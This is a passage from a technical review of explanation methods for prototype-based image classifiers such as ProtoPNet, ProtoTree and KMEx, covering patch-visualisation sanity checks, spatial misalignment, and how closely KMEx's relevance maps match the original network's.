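Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, compared this method with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) and SmoothGrads, which both trace the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrads also averages its results over noisy copies of the image. They blacked out the pixels that each method rated most important, up to 2% of the image, and measured what share of the similarity remained, which should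 be small for a good method.

For the prototypes of a ProtoTree trained on CUB-200, the average share left after blacking out the selected pixels was 0.98 with the usual method, 0.91 with SmoothGrads and 0.78 with PRP. Blacking out random pixels left 0.99, so the usual method was barely better than choosing pixels at random. The methods differed less for ProtoPNet, with 0.39 for the usual method and 0.31 for PRP on a ResNet50. The photographs used for ProtoPNet were cropped to the bird, which makes the bird harder to miss.

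The choice of method can completely change how much the background seems to matter. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a highlighted patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. The table gives the percentage of prototypes whose patches counted as background.

| Model | Usual method | SmoothGrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 35.4 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
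| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Most of ProtoTree's background prototypes therefore appeared to show background only because of how the researchers drew them. But with a VGG19, a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes still fell on the background under PRP, so the drawing method doesn't explain every background patch. The two tracing methods also disagree about ProtoTree, so its true share of background prototypes is uncertain. Xu-Darme and colleagues add that locating the bird correctly doesn't guarantee that the network uses features a person could understand.

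A more direct test is to change only what lies outside the rectangle. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altering those pixels to weaken the strongest match as much as possible. ProtoPNet's similarity score fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. If the rectangles had contained all the evidence, the similarity score wouldn't have changed.

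This is a worst case, because the alterations were designed to do harm. Sacha and colleagues also reduced the problem by hiding random parts of the images during training and penalising the network when hiding everything outside the highlighted area changed the similarities. With this training, the score fell by only 1.7%, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.0%.

The pictures of whole-image prototypes in KMEx have no rectangles, so they can't mislead anyone in this way, but they also don't show where the evidence is. The versions of KMEx that work with regions are more likely to mislead, because a viewer may assume that each position in their coloured maps describes only what lies beneath the colour. For local explanations, Gautam and colleagues use PRP, which did best in most of these comparisons.

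### Do the pictures explain the original network?

KMEx is about as accurate as the original network, but the two models may still make different predictions. On CUB-200, each gets between 21% and 22% of the test photographs wrong. If they never got the same photograph wrong, they would disagree on 43% of them. The real figure is probably much lower, and could be found by counting the disagreements.

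Models can make identical predictions but use different features to make them. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers, one for redness and one for tail length. All the training images of species A are at (2, 2), red with a long tail, and all those of species B are at (0, 0), grey with a short tail. The original classifier uses only redness and predicts A if it is above 1. KMEx places its prototypes at (2, 2) and (0, 0), so it uses both numbers and predicts A if their sum is above 2.

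Both models classify every training image correctly. A new image of a dull red bird with a short tail lies at (1.5, 0). The original network predicts A, but KMEx predicts B because the image is 2.06 from A's prototype and 1.5 from B's. A viewer who sees a long-tailed bird as the picture for A might conclude that tail length matters, which is true of KMEx but not of the original network.

#### Comparing relevance maps

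Gautam and colleagues tested how closely the two models' local explanations agree. They used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which distributes a prediction's score over the pixels of the image. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute relevance among the three colour channels, then scaled the map so that it added up to 1. With $a_r$ for pixel $r$ in the new model's map and $b_r$ for the same pixel in the original network's map, the divergence is

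$$D=\sum_r a_r\log\frac{a_r}{b_r}.$$

It is zero only if the maps are identical. The table gives averages over 100 test images from each dataset.

| Dataset | KMEx | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.130 | 0.749 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.105 | 1.071 |
| SVHN | 0.115 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.117 | 0.896 |
| STL-10 | 0.461 | 2.598 |
| QuickDraw | 0.088 | 0.898 |
| CelebA | 0.717 | 4.785 |

Gautam and colleagues found that KMEx was also closer to the original than FLINT and ProtoVAE were. On CelebA, for example, ProtoVAE's divergence was 1.200.

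Suppose the original network's map puts half of the relevance on the bird and half on the background. If the new map puts 70% on the bird, the divergence is 0.08. If it puts everything on the bird, the divergence is 0.69. The lowest values for KMEx are therefore small but not negligible, and the value for CelebA, 0.717, is large. However, grouping pixels into regions can only lower the divergence, so part of the CelebA value may come from differences between neighbouring pixels within the same part of a face.

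The comparison gives KMEx an advantage because it shares almost all its computation with the original model, while the other models train new encoders, so their maps come from different networks. Gautam and colleagues say they expected this result. Two ordinary ResNet34s with different random starts would probably also have different maps, and measuring that difference would show how much of ProtoPNet's divergence is due to prototypes.

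The maps also don't show the sign of the relevance, so they can be identical even if a red crown counts in favour of a class in one model and against it in the other. Each map explains one prediction for one image, so close agreement between maps doesn't directly test the row of pictures that represents a whole class.

When a model has one prototype per class, we can directly compare its reasons for a decision with those of the original network. The original network decides between classes $j$ and $l$ along the direction $c_j-c_l$, the difference between their weight vectors. KMEx decides along $p_j-p_l$, the difference between their prototypes. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is close to 1, both models weigh the features in nearly the same way. In the red bird example, the cosine similarity is 0.71.

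If the two directions differ a lot, the user can still avoid the problem by using KMEx itself to make the predictions.
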